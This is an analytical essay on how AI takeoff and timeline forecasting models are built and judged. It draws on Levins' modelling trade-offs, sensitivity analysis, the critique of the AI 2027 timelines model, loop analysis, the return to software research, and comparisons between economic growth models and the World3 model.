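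Kwa ran into the same limit when he considered testing his model on data from before 2026. He thought this was probably not feasible, because the model mainly describes automation and AI automated very little research before 2025. Forecasts of uplift over the next year or so therefore come fairly close to meeting the condition for a successful sloppy model. Forecasts of the AC meet it only in part, since they extend the trend by another four doublings or more. Forecasts of the period from the AC to superintelligence don't meet it at all, and fitting today's data better would help little.

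### Effective dimension

Puy and colleagues studied models for which there are no suitable data to fit or test against, which is the situation of AI models once takeoff begins. They argue that adding detail to such models usually makes the results more uncertain. What counts in their analysis is the effective dimension of a model, which they measure in two ways:

- k_t is the number of parameters with a total Sobol index above 0.05.
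- k_s is the largest number of parameters whose joint interactions have to be included to explain 99% of the variance.

With the illustrative ranges used earlier, all three parameters in the uplift formula matter, so its k_t is 3. Their separate effects explain 95% of the variance, and interactions between pairs explain the rest, so its k_s is 2.

The researchers generated more than two million artificial models by randomly combining 13 kinds of equation. The spread of the results tended to grow with the number of parameters and especially with the order of the interactions, but there were many exceptions. An extra parameter that doesn't interact with the others may make little difference, and models with different effective dimensions sometimes had the same variance.

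Puy and colleagues then looked at models that could inform policy. One follows radioactive material from buried waste through a protective buffer, into the surrounding rock and then into drinking water. Along the way, the number of influential parameters rises from one to two, then five, then six, and uncertainty increases most between the buffer and the rock. They concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer rather than the dose people receive. By the same reasoning, an AI rule based on training compute or measured uplift would be better justified than one based on a forecast date for superintelligence.

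In three models of the Covid-19 epidemic, adding a simple form of vaccination hardly changed the uncertainty. But adding separate levels of immunity after one and two doses raised it so much that, later in the simulation, the researchers could no longer identify the effects of vaccination or the best time to intervene.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Gutenkunst and colleagues because the two groups treated parameters differently. Puy and colleagues varied each parameter independently, as if each had been estimated separately, whereas Gutenkunst and colleagues fitted them collectively, which keeps only the combinations that match the data. The AI Futures Project adds some correlations between parameters by judgement, which can partly substitute for a fit if the judgement is right.

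A wider range of results can reflect uncertainty that a simpler model leaves out. The three-parameter uplift formula keeps the doubling time constant. Suppose a modeller adds a fourth parameter that lets each doubling take up to 10% more or less time than the one before. With Kokotajlo's values for the other three parameters, the forecast widens from 21 months to a range of about 18 to 25. If present uplift is 1.04, it widens from 44 months to a range of about 30 to 67, because the changes accumulate over more doublings. This uncertainty already existed when the shorter formula fixed the change at zero. Puy and colleagues accept that extra detail can be useful for exploring what a set of assumptions implies. A modeller who leaves out a parameter to get a narrower forecast should at least have a reason to think its effect is small.

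## Whether people can understand what a large model says

Levins doubted that anyone could solve the equations of a brute-force model, and he thought the solution would mean nothing to biologists even if someone did. Computers have removed most of the first difficulty. They have helped less with the second, because a person can run a program a thousand times and still not know why it gives the answer it does.

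### What faster computers have changed

Levins expected computing speed to be an obstacle, but it no longer is. GATE redraws its charts while the user waits, and the AI Futures Project can run its model many times for one forecast.

Computing still limits what goes into the models, however. According to *GATE*, discoveries by AI that raise productivity across the economy would, under many parameter values, produce hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, output passes every finite level within two years. Epoch AI left this effect out, although it is one of the most discussed ways in which AI could change the economy. This was partly because unbounded consumption is hard to handle in a model that searches for the best consumption plan, and partly because Epoch AI would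 have had to add limits on energy and raw materials.

Computing time also explains why the planner in GATE's research add-on never revises its plan when it turns out to be wrong. Epoch AI could have let it make a new plan every year, but each simulation would have taken much longer. Levins worried about modellers who write equations they can't solve. Modellers today mostly avoid this by leaving mechanisms out, which is harder to notice than a program that crashes.

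Epoch AI warns that three parameters in particular can make the search for the best plan go wrong. The first is ρ, which governs substitution between tasks. If ρ is far below zero, output depends almost entirely on the scarcest task, and more of anything else adds almost nothing. The second is the compute gap, which makes automation jump if it is too narrow. The third is η, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth consumption to the power −η. At GATE's default of 1.45, a 100-fold rise in consumption cuts that value to about 1/800 of what it was, and at 6, the top of the range, to about a trillionth. The program searches for changes that improve the total, and it finds almost none in those rich years.

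GATE has two built-in checks for such failures. The first solves the problem again with a much cruder plan, which uses a single set of decisions for each phase of automation. If the crude plan scores higher, the main search got stuck. The second changes how the model values very high consumption, solves again, and tests whether the new plan scores higher by the original standard. A plan can pass both checks and still not be the best one, so a user who raises η and sees investment drop can't tell from the chart alone whether the planner became more cautious or the search failed.

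### Three ways for a result to have no meaning

Levins' phrase "would have no meaning for us" can describe an unreadable formula, an output nobody can explain, or an output that is irrelevant to any decision.

The complaint about formulas doesn't apply to a simulation that returns curves, because any official can see from a chart that output rises faster after 2035. But a curve from GATE shows the result for only one set of inputs, whereas a readable formula, such as the one for two competing species, shows what happens to species 1 at every growth rate of species 2.

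The problem of explanation applies in part. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. GATE is opaque in this sense, since nobody follows 800 numbers through every round of adjustment. But an official mainly needs to know which assumptions produced the result, and modellers can often find that out by experimenting on the model. When Davidson switched off AI's help with research in his model, his estimate of the length of takeoff rose from about five years to about twelve.

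The AI Futures Project has explained a much more complicated difference. With median parameters, its December 2025 model put the superhuman coder about five years later than its previous model had. The project attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, and about one year each to revised parameter values, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of compute for experiments. A policymaker could follow that explanation and argue with it.

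The same comparison also exposed two mistakes in the earlier model. It implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder over time, and a bug in its code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Although the modellers could run the program whenever they liked, they had published forecasts from it without noticing either problem.

Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg's *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010) describes climate models that grew over decades from many interacting modules. Scientists adjusted the modules to one another, sometimes with improvised fixes, until the whole model performed well. When such a model disagrees with the data, they often can't tell which module caused the mismatch, because an error in one may be compensating for an error in another.

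Models of AI takeoff are younger and much smaller, so it is easier to trace a result to its causes. This could become harder if modellers fit all the parameters together, as in the models of living cells, because each value would then mean little on its own. Modellers may therefore need one model for better predictions and another for a clearer explanation.

Work on social simulation has added tractability to Levins' three virtues of generality, realism and precision. On this view a modeller can combine all three, but the resulting model will be too complicated to analyse. This also answers part of Orzack and Sober's criticism, since it allows that a model can improve in all three and still become less useful.

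Whether a model's output matters for a decision depends on the decision-maker. Suppose a regulator needs three years to set up inspections of data centres. She will be late whether the model forecasts an Automated Coder (AC) in 21 months or 25, so refining the forecast from one to the other doesn't help her. A change from 21 months to 60 would matter a great deal. Faster computers can't determine which differences would change her plans, but a modeller can ask her in advance.

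### One number for self-improvement

Levins' remedy for too many parameters was to look for a sufficient parameter. The best candidate in the AI models is the return to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run each time research effort doubles.

Suppose AI has automated software research and the supply of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an equation that then becomes

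growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

where S is software efficiency, c is a constant, and λ and β have the roles of λ and φ in GATE. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Since r is λ/β, the question is whether r is greater than 1.

This is a great simplification, and past data constrain the ratio better than they constrain either exponent, but they don't settle the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1. These estimates rest on very imperfect measures of research inputs and outputs.

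*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tests a similar condition with more recent evidence. In its rough calibration, self-improvement sustains itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI performance, raises research productivity by more than 15%. Anthropic would meet this condition if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, which is probably too high, works out to only 9% per point. This suggests that returns are below the threshold for now, although the paper has "almost no evidence" for this number because uplift studies don't report capability gains in a usable form.

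Like any sufficient parameter, r loses information. It shows whether progress speeds up but not how quickly. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 5% less time than the last. If λ is 1.5 and β is 1.2, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 19% less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a thousandfold improvement takes about 36 months in the first case and 21 in the second.

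Nor is r always the right test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the condition depends on σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that r is 1.5:

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute easily. The condition is λ > β, and an explosion is possible.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With a share of one half, that is 0.3, which is less than 0.4, so progress fades.
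- If σ is below 1, extra researchers end up waiting for chips. An explosion then requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI.

According to METR, the AI Futures Model's median estimate of the exponent linking labour and compute is about −0.15, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.87. In that model, therefore, an unlimited number of AI programmers could not produce an explosion. Better research taste still could, because it makes each experiment more valuable without requiring more chips.

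A single number may also be too crude to measure software quality. An efficiency gain lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher, while a capability gain makes each copy better, and a hundred average researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls it unclear how a single measure should weigh the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency returns from capability returns and derives a modified condition, r* > 1. This condition is as simple as the original, but checking whether it holds takes more measurements.

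The AI Futures Project prefers to summarize its model with a different number, b. This is the time one doubling of AI's research speed-up takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, assuming that only research taste improves. It depends on how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, how fast AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the median case b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The project objects that Davidson and Houlden's r converts every improvement into an equivalent number of parallel workers, which it considers a less natural unit than taste.

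Levins faced the same choice with his two formulas for niche breadth and recommended reporting both. For policy, b has the advantage of showing both whether progress accelerates and how fast.

### What the extra parameters buy

The AI Futures Project reports that its three-parameter uplift formula gives similar results to its full 33-parameter model. Thomas Kwa built METR's eight-parameter alternative in about 15 hours and found the full model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". If three parameters are enough to forecast the AC, modelers need another reason to include the other thirty.

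The dates agree partly because the modellers tune the full model to the same present uplift and doubling time that go into the formula. Until the AC is close, uplift minus 1 also grows almost exponentially in the full model, as the formula assumes. Eli Lifland had looked at the formula's results before choosing his uplift parameters. The similar dates are good evidence that many of the other parameters hardly affect the date of the AC once the uplift trend is fixed, but much weaker evidence that the date is right.

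The extra detail is useful for other questions, such as what would happen if a government stopped all growth in the compute available for AI. The short formula can't show the effect, because its doubling time is an input. METR's equations link the doubling time to the growth of effective compute. With Kwa's starting growth rates, stopping the growth in compute lengthens the doubling time from 5 months to 8, and Kokotajlo's wait for the AC from 21 months to 34. Even these times are probably too short, because experiments need chips, so software progress would also slow. The full AI Futures Model includes this effect, along with the time needed to train each new system.

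Modeling takeoff also requires more detail. Kwa says his model covers the time until AI automates research but not what follows, because it doesn't model research taste separately. The AI Futures Model uses about six more parameters for taste, and they are among the hardest to measure. The extra detail lets users model takeoff but doesn't make the results reliable. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of the AC, and that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values.

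### The dispute over Davidson's small model

A model with few parameters can still rest on a long and difficult argument about their values. Davidson and Tom Houlden's model for Forethought depends mainly on r, on the initial speed-up from automating research, on the distance to the limits of software, and on the diminishing returns to adding parallel researchers. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic accepted that the equations were simple but objected to how Davidson had estimated the inputs. The critic thought the paper's 40 pages, Monte Carlo simulation and equations from growth economics made it look more rigorous than the evidence justified.

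Davidson replied that the best approach is to find a few key parameters and examine each from as many angles as possible, because using fewer angles would have made his estimates less robust. He argued that the simulation added no complexity to the estimates, showed what his guesses implied, and let others substitute their own. He asked which piece of evidence he should have left out to improve the predictions, rather than to make the paper look less impressive.

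Another reader compared the exercise to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when the side is uncertain by 10%. This reader thought the outcome depends almost entirely on the limits of software, which could mean either somewhat better programming or godlike machines. Davidson had estimated those limits largely by asking people with relevant expertise to guess how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the brain. In the comments on Forethought's paper, he conceded that this parameter was much more uncertain than the range in his simulation implied. He also added warnings about guesswork and removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big the explosion would be.

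Davidson was right that careful estimation doesn't make a small model harder to understand. His readers quickly found the weakest parameter, which would have been much harder in a model with 33 parameters. But the critic was right that someone who reads only the headline forecast may assume all the inputs are equally well supported, even though many pages of careful work on r do nothing to reduce the uncertainty about the limits of software. A forecaster can reduce that risk by putting the weakest input next to the headline result.

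### Loop analysis

In the 1970s, Levins also introduced loop analysis, a method that needs no parameter values. The modeller decides only whether each variable raises or lowers each of the others. That is sometimes enough to work out whether a variable will rise or fall when something disturbs the system.

Take three variables: AI capability (A), the amount of automated research (R) and the strictness of limits on compute (L). Because AI is progressing all the time, let each stand for a departure from its present trend. When the system has settled after a disturbance,

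aA = bR − cL + u

dR = eA − fL

gL = hA + w

The letters a to h are positive numbers that nobody has measured. Automated research raises capability, and capability makes more automated research possible. Limits on compute reduce both, and governments tighten the limits as capability rises. The letters a, d and g show how strongly each variable resists a push away from its trend. The letters u and w stand for outside disturbances, such as a breakthrough by human researchers (u) or a new law that restricts compute (w).

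Solving the equations for the effect of the law on capability gives

A = −(bf + cd) × w / D

where D = adg + bfh + cdh − beg. If the system settles at all, D is positive. The effect of the law on capability is then negative whatever the values of the other letters. The law lowers capability directly by taking chips away from training, which is the term cd, and indirectly by slowing automated research, which is bf. Governments may relax the limits somewhat as capability falls, but this can't reverse the effect.

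The effect of a breakthrough on automated research is ambiguous:

R = (eg − fh) × u / D

Better AI can do more research, but it also leads governments to tighten the limits, which leaves less compute for research. With a, c, d, f and g set to 1 and b and e set to 0.5, a breakthrough of size 1 raises automated research by 0.29 if governments respond weakly (h = 0.2) and lowers it by 0.22 if they respond strongly (h = 1). A researcher can tell whether the effect is positive or negative by finding out whether eg is larger than fh, without measuring all eight parameters.

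A serious limitation of the method is that it ignores the size of effects, so a law that delays AI by a week gets the same minus sign as one that delays it by ten years. The signs also depend on which links the modeller draws. If a shortage of chips drives companies to automate more research in search of efficient algorithms, limits on compute raise R instead of lowering it. The law's effect on capability is then ambiguous too. Larger systems often have opposing routes between variables, so the method can determine fewer of the signs.

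Loop analysis also assumes that the system settles, which an intelligence explosion by definition does not. If *be* is larger than *ad*, capability and automated research drive each other upwards without end unless something restrains them. Limits on compute can restrain them only if *h*(*bf* + *cd*) is larger than *g*(*be* − *ad*), and checking this requires estimating the strength of the links.

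## Errors in structure and agreement between models

The dates in a takeoff forecast depend on the modeller's structural assumptions, as the signs in a loop analysis do. If an equation is wrong, running the model thousands of times with different parameter values won't correct it. The clearest example comes from the AI Futures Project, which replaced its forecasting model in 2025 and published how much each revision had changed the forecast date.

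### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. It came with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is as productive on its own as a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each. Some newspapers later implied that the modellers had been confident about 2027. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* denies this. The modellers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later.

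The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's trend in time horizons. The time horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double in the median case. The modellers gave 45% weight to a faster-than-exponential curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Before any allowance for AI's help with research,

time for n doublings = t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

where t₁ is the time the first doubling takes and d is 0.9. As n increases, dⁿ shrinks to zero and the total approaches t₁/(1 − d), which is 45 months. On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

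In June 2025, a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model. One complaint was that the date when the time horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on how capable AI is now. The table shows how many months the time horizon takes to reach one working year (2,000 hours), again assuming AI doesn't help with research.

| Time horizon today | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
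|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 219 months | 45 months |

With steady doubling, the far less capable AI needs another 13 years. On the faster curve it needs only 11 more months, which is absurd.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the present time horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. With that correction, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years, so the result is no longer absurd. The answer is reasonable, but it means users can't safely change one of these parameters without changing the other.

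The project gives two arguments for choosing this curve. The main one is that the trend must bend upwards if AI is ever to beat people at tasks of every length. The other is that long projects depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less progress than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. Both arguments give some reason to expect a bend, but neither shows when it will come or how sharp it will be.

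Eli Lifland tried to estimate the sharpness from his own sense of how hard coding tasks are, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His judgements implied a d of about 0.93 for tasks lasting between hours and weeks, and about 0.7 for tasks lasting between weeks and years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a constant d of 0.93 gives an infinite time horizon after 64 months, and a constant d of 0.7 gives one after 15 months. No single value matched his intuitions, but he found no better curve that was equally simple. He kept the formula for the next model, with a median d of 0.92.

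Past data couldn't settle the question either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's measurements, and both matched closely. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, but thought its own arguments should have led it to put more than 45% weight on faster-than-exponential growth.

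titotal also found an outright mistake. The model multiplied the speed of research by a factor for AI's help, which was about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder in Lifland's median case. Halfway between, the program used the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply that method to the factor minus 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. titotal ran the model backwards and got factors below 1 for earlier years, as if AI had once slowed research down. The modellers hadn't run this check before publication. Correcting the error alone moved the median nine months later.

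This correction and others, many of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The project's best-known graph showed an illustrative curve that the timelines model had not produced, and a bug also made the curve steeper in 2025 than the modellers intended. Some of the modellers then cited new data as support for AI 2027 because the data lay close to the curve. The project apologised for the bug and added that the model's actual central path was lower in 2025, so the comparison had understated the case for fast progress. That may be right, but readers who used the graph to judge the model were not looking at its output.

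titotal thought that a model needs strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. The AI Futures Project replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the future of AI, even if she refuses to put a number on it. This is a good defence of building models. It is less helpful for deciding how much weight a particular curve deserves.

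### How new equations moved the date

With Lifland's median parameters, the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder on the faster curve and September 2028 with steady doubling. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, gave December 2031. The new date was therefore between 3.25 and 5 years later. The table sorts the AI Futures Project's breakdown of the five-year difference, summarised earlier, by type of change:

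| Change | Approximate delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Less help from AI with research before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Mostly equations, plus the interpolation bug |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | 1 year | Equations |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year | Input values |
| Revised parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons | 1 year | Parameter values |

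About three of the five years came from equations and code. Slower measured progress in time horizons accounted for 0.6 years of the last row. The modellers said improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

The old model had no equation for diminishing returns. If AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency grew twice as fast forever, so after ten years the company would have made 20 years' worth of progress. In the new model, improvements get harder to find as software improves. Suppose research effort already doubles every two years. A one-off doubling then only brings effort to the level it would have reached two years later. Progress speeds up at first, but the total gain approaches two years and never exceeds it. No choice of parameter values in the old model could have produced this pattern.

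But parameter values can matter as much as structure. Davidson's takeoff model originally gave a median of about 2040 for transformative AI. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting some key parameters moves the median to about 2030, a larger change than any in the table.

The choice between exponential and faster growth remained important in the new model. Switching to a plain exponential moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder (AC) five years later, to 2034. In the old model, the same kind of switch delayed the date by only 20 months. The two figures use different forecasters' parameters and slightly different milestones, but the old model's exaggerated research speed-up probably explains part of the gap, since it would have sped up progress under either assumption and so made the choice between them look less important than it was.

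### The uncertainty that sampling misses

Let Y be the forecast date and M the choice of model. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The expression E[Var(Y | M)] is the average variance within each model, and Var(E[Y | M]) is the variance between the models' mean dates. A Monte Carlo run inside one model measures only the variance within that model. Suppose that two models are equally credible, each gives a standard deviation of two years, and their mean dates are five years apart. The combined variance is 4 + 6.25 = 10.25, which gives a standard deviation of 3.2 years, whereas a forecaster who uses either model alone reports two years.

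The same thing happened with the real models. Both sampled their parameters from wide ranges, yet the new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

Lifland tries to allow for errors in the model by adjusting his forecasts by hand. In April 2025 the more elaborate version of the old model gave a median of December 2028, but he chose 2030. In December 2025 he moved his median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile to 2085, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Widening the range makes sense when the equations are uncertain, but moving the median later is harder to justify, because an unknown error can also make a forecast too late.

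In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributed this mostly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecasts changed little in August.

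In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This implied that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the AI 2027 scenario had placed five months later. All the forecasters now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all AI research without people, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

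The project's new forecast is back to the year in its original scenario, but that doesn't mean the original equations were right. The old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug that made progress too fast, and a wrong model can still give the right date. The estimate behind the November forecast is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3.

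### Three methods inside one model

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when the AC will arrive in three ways, by extending trends in time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which surprised the modellers. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the results, and he became somewhat more confident.

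Levins would have called a result robust if models with different simplifications all reached it from a shared core. Here the part that varies is the trend that fixes how capable an AC has to be. Nearly everything else belongs to the core:

- One number, effective compute, determines how capable AI is, and some finite amount of it is enough for an AC.
- All three methods use the same forecasts of the leading company's chips and staff, which the modellers had not updated since December 2025.
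- The same equations describe how AI speeds up research.
- The same three people choose the parameter values, including the level that each trend has to reach.

If revenue and uplift give dates similar to those from METR's time horizons, the forecast no longer depends on time horizons alone. They were a weak basis for it because nobody knew what horizon an AC needs. But an error in the core would move all three dates together. If the supply of chips stopped growing, for example, effective compute would grow more slowly, and so would time horizons, uplift and the part of revenue that depends on capability.

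The methods would also give similar dates with quite different thresholds, because all three quantities are growing fast. A tenfold error in a threshold shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which is about 13 months if time horizons double every four months and 17 months if uplift minus 1 doubles every five. Revenue growing sixfold a year, in the middle of the modellers' range, takes 15 months to grow tenfold. Someone could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about what an AC requires on one of these scales and still get a date within a year and a half of the others. The agreement is good evidence against thousandfold errors, which would move a date by more than three years.

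The guesses also weren't fully independent. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, apart from Lifland's early look at the uplift formula. Even without seeing results, a forecaster who expects an AC in two years may find a threshold reasonable because today's trend would reach it in about two years.

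For a government, agreement between two forecasters who started out disagreeing would be more informative than agreement between three methods used by one person. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and much of the same evidence, but their medians for the AC were two years apart. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noted that their forecasts for expert-level AI hadn't drawn closer either. Lifland replied that the absolute difference had stayed similar and called the situation "somewhat concerning". Their forecasts did move closer in November, after METR's estimate gave them a new measurement to react to.

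A stricter test would use models that have less in common. METR's eight-parameter model does not use time horizons, and its forecast of 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 came from someone outside the AI Futures Project. However, it still relies on effective compute and partly on other models' parameter ranges.

AI revenue can be extrapolated until it matches the world economy without modelling research. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading company's revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The method is crude, because every earlier technology boom levelled off long before that point, but its errors depend little on the shape of the time-horizon curve.

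Surveys have even less in common with the model, and their forecasts agree with it less. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. The two questions describe almost the same ability, so the answers are weak evidence about either date. Still, the forecasts that cluster around 2030 come mainly from people who extend recent trends.

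### Why growth models disagree

Economic forecasts differ much more than these dates. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared published scenarios for world output up to 2050. These range from AI raising GDP by a few per cent over a decade to explosive growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth to rise towards 20–30% a year once AI can do all human work. Ten years of growth at that rate would make the economy 6 to 14 times as large.

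Low forecasts usually come from models in which AI takes over a limited set of tasks. The economist Daron Acemoglu has used models of this kind. Suppose that AI takes over tasks that account for 5% of the economy's costs and makes them 15% cheaper. Total costs then fall by 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%, and output rises by about as much. Even if AI did those tasks for free, output would rise by only about 5%. The calculation is hard to fault as long as the other 95% of the economy stays as it is.

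The result changes if machines can stand in for people more generally. Let K be machines, including computers, and L human labour, which stays fixed. A standard formula for output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily machines replace labour. If K and L both start at 1, output depends on σ as follows:

| σ | Output with 100 times more machines | Output with a million times more machines |
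|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 |

When σ is 2/3, human labour is a bottleneck, and output cannot rise above 4. When σ is 1, output has no ceiling, but each new machine adds less than the last, and eventually savings only replace the machines that wear out. When σ is 2, an extra machine always adds at least a quarter of a unit of output. If people save 40% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, long-run growth is 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.05, or 5% a year, without any new technology. If they save only 15%, growth still stops. This is why Growiec and Prettner place the threshold for lasting growth at a value of σ above 1 that depends on the other parameters.

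Even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the human bottleneck disappears once AI can do all of them, as in GATE. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that people can accumulate computers but not human brains, so if computers can do all essential work, output can grow about as fast as the stock of computers. They base their figure of 20–30% a year on the historical pace of Moore's law. They also assume that enough energy and other hardware will be available, so a modeller who expects power shortages would get a lower figure from the same equations.

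AI-driven research removes another limit. If AI makes discoveries that raise productivity everywhere, a richer economy can pay for more computers, which AI can use to make more discoveries. Calculations like Acemoglu's leave out this feedback loop, and GATE includes it only within the AI industry.

These models also forecast the effects of different kinds of AI. O'Neill and colleagues point out that low forecasts are based only on the abilities of recent systems such as GPT-4, and assume slow adoption and limited demand. High forecasts assume general AI that improves itself. An economist could accept a low forecast for AI that stays roughly as capable as those recent systems and a high one for AI that can do everything.

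A finance ministry should therefore not average the forecasts. The midpoint between 0.3% and 30% a year is about 15%, which is far too high if bottlenecks persist and far too low if they disappear. Better estimates of either model's parameters wouldn't show whether the bottlenecks will persist. The ministry would learn more by tracking which tasks companies still can't automate, whether those tasks slow the rest of production, and whether AI is speeding up research outside the AI industry.

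## What happened when other fields used large models for policy

Levins cited no cases to support his remark that very large models had not predicted better than simpler ones. Since the 1960s governments and campaigners have used large simulations of cities, the world economy, the climate and epidemics, all built partly on guesses. Other researchers have rerun several of these models or compared their results with what happened, so we can check how well they did.

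### World models

In 1970 Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had modelled companies and cities as systems of feedback loops, attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a loose group concerned with global problems. According to *American Scientist* (2012), he sketched a model of the world's economy and environment on the flight home and had a prototype running a few weeks later. He published it in *World Dynamics* in 1971. A team that included Donella and Dennis Meadows then built a larger version, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which has sold 10 million copies, according to the same article.

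In most runs, population and industry grow until resources run short or pollution becomes too severe, and then collapse. The books were meant to persuade governments and the public that growth itself had to stop, not to inform any particular decision. Nordhaus (1992) thought readers were eager for them because people were already worried about population, pollution and, after 1973, oil prices.

The economist William Nordhaus had attacked Forrester's model much earlier, in *World dynamics: measurement without data* (Nordhaus, 1973). He counted 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships in the model and found that Forrester had taken none of them from data. One of his examples was Forrester's assumption that more food leads to more births, even though birth rates had fallen in countries that became richer and better fed.

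Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had taken one link out of the model and compared it with data in which everything else was changing too. In the whole model, higher living standards and crowding reduce births, so total births can fall even as food supplies improve. They were right about that equation, but showing that a link is compatible with the data is much easier than estimating it. Ugo Bardi, writing for Resilience, defends Forrester more broadly, saying that economists expect change to be smooth, while real systems sometimes crash. That is a good reason to build models that can crash, but it doesn't show that Forrester's model gets the causes of a crash right.

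The collapse depended on leaving out steady technical progress, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the world has enough of some resource to last 250 years at today's rate of use, and use grows by 4% a year. The resource then runs out after about 60 years. Doubling the stock adds only 16 years, so a modeller who tests different stocks will conclude that the shortage is almost unavoidable. Now suppose that technology also cuts the amount needed per unit of output by 4.5% a year. Use then shrinks by about 0.5% a year, all future use adds up to about 200 years' worth at today's rate, and the resource never runs out. Testing different values for the stock, which is a parameter, would not have revealed how much the result depended on the structural assumption that there was no steady technical progress.

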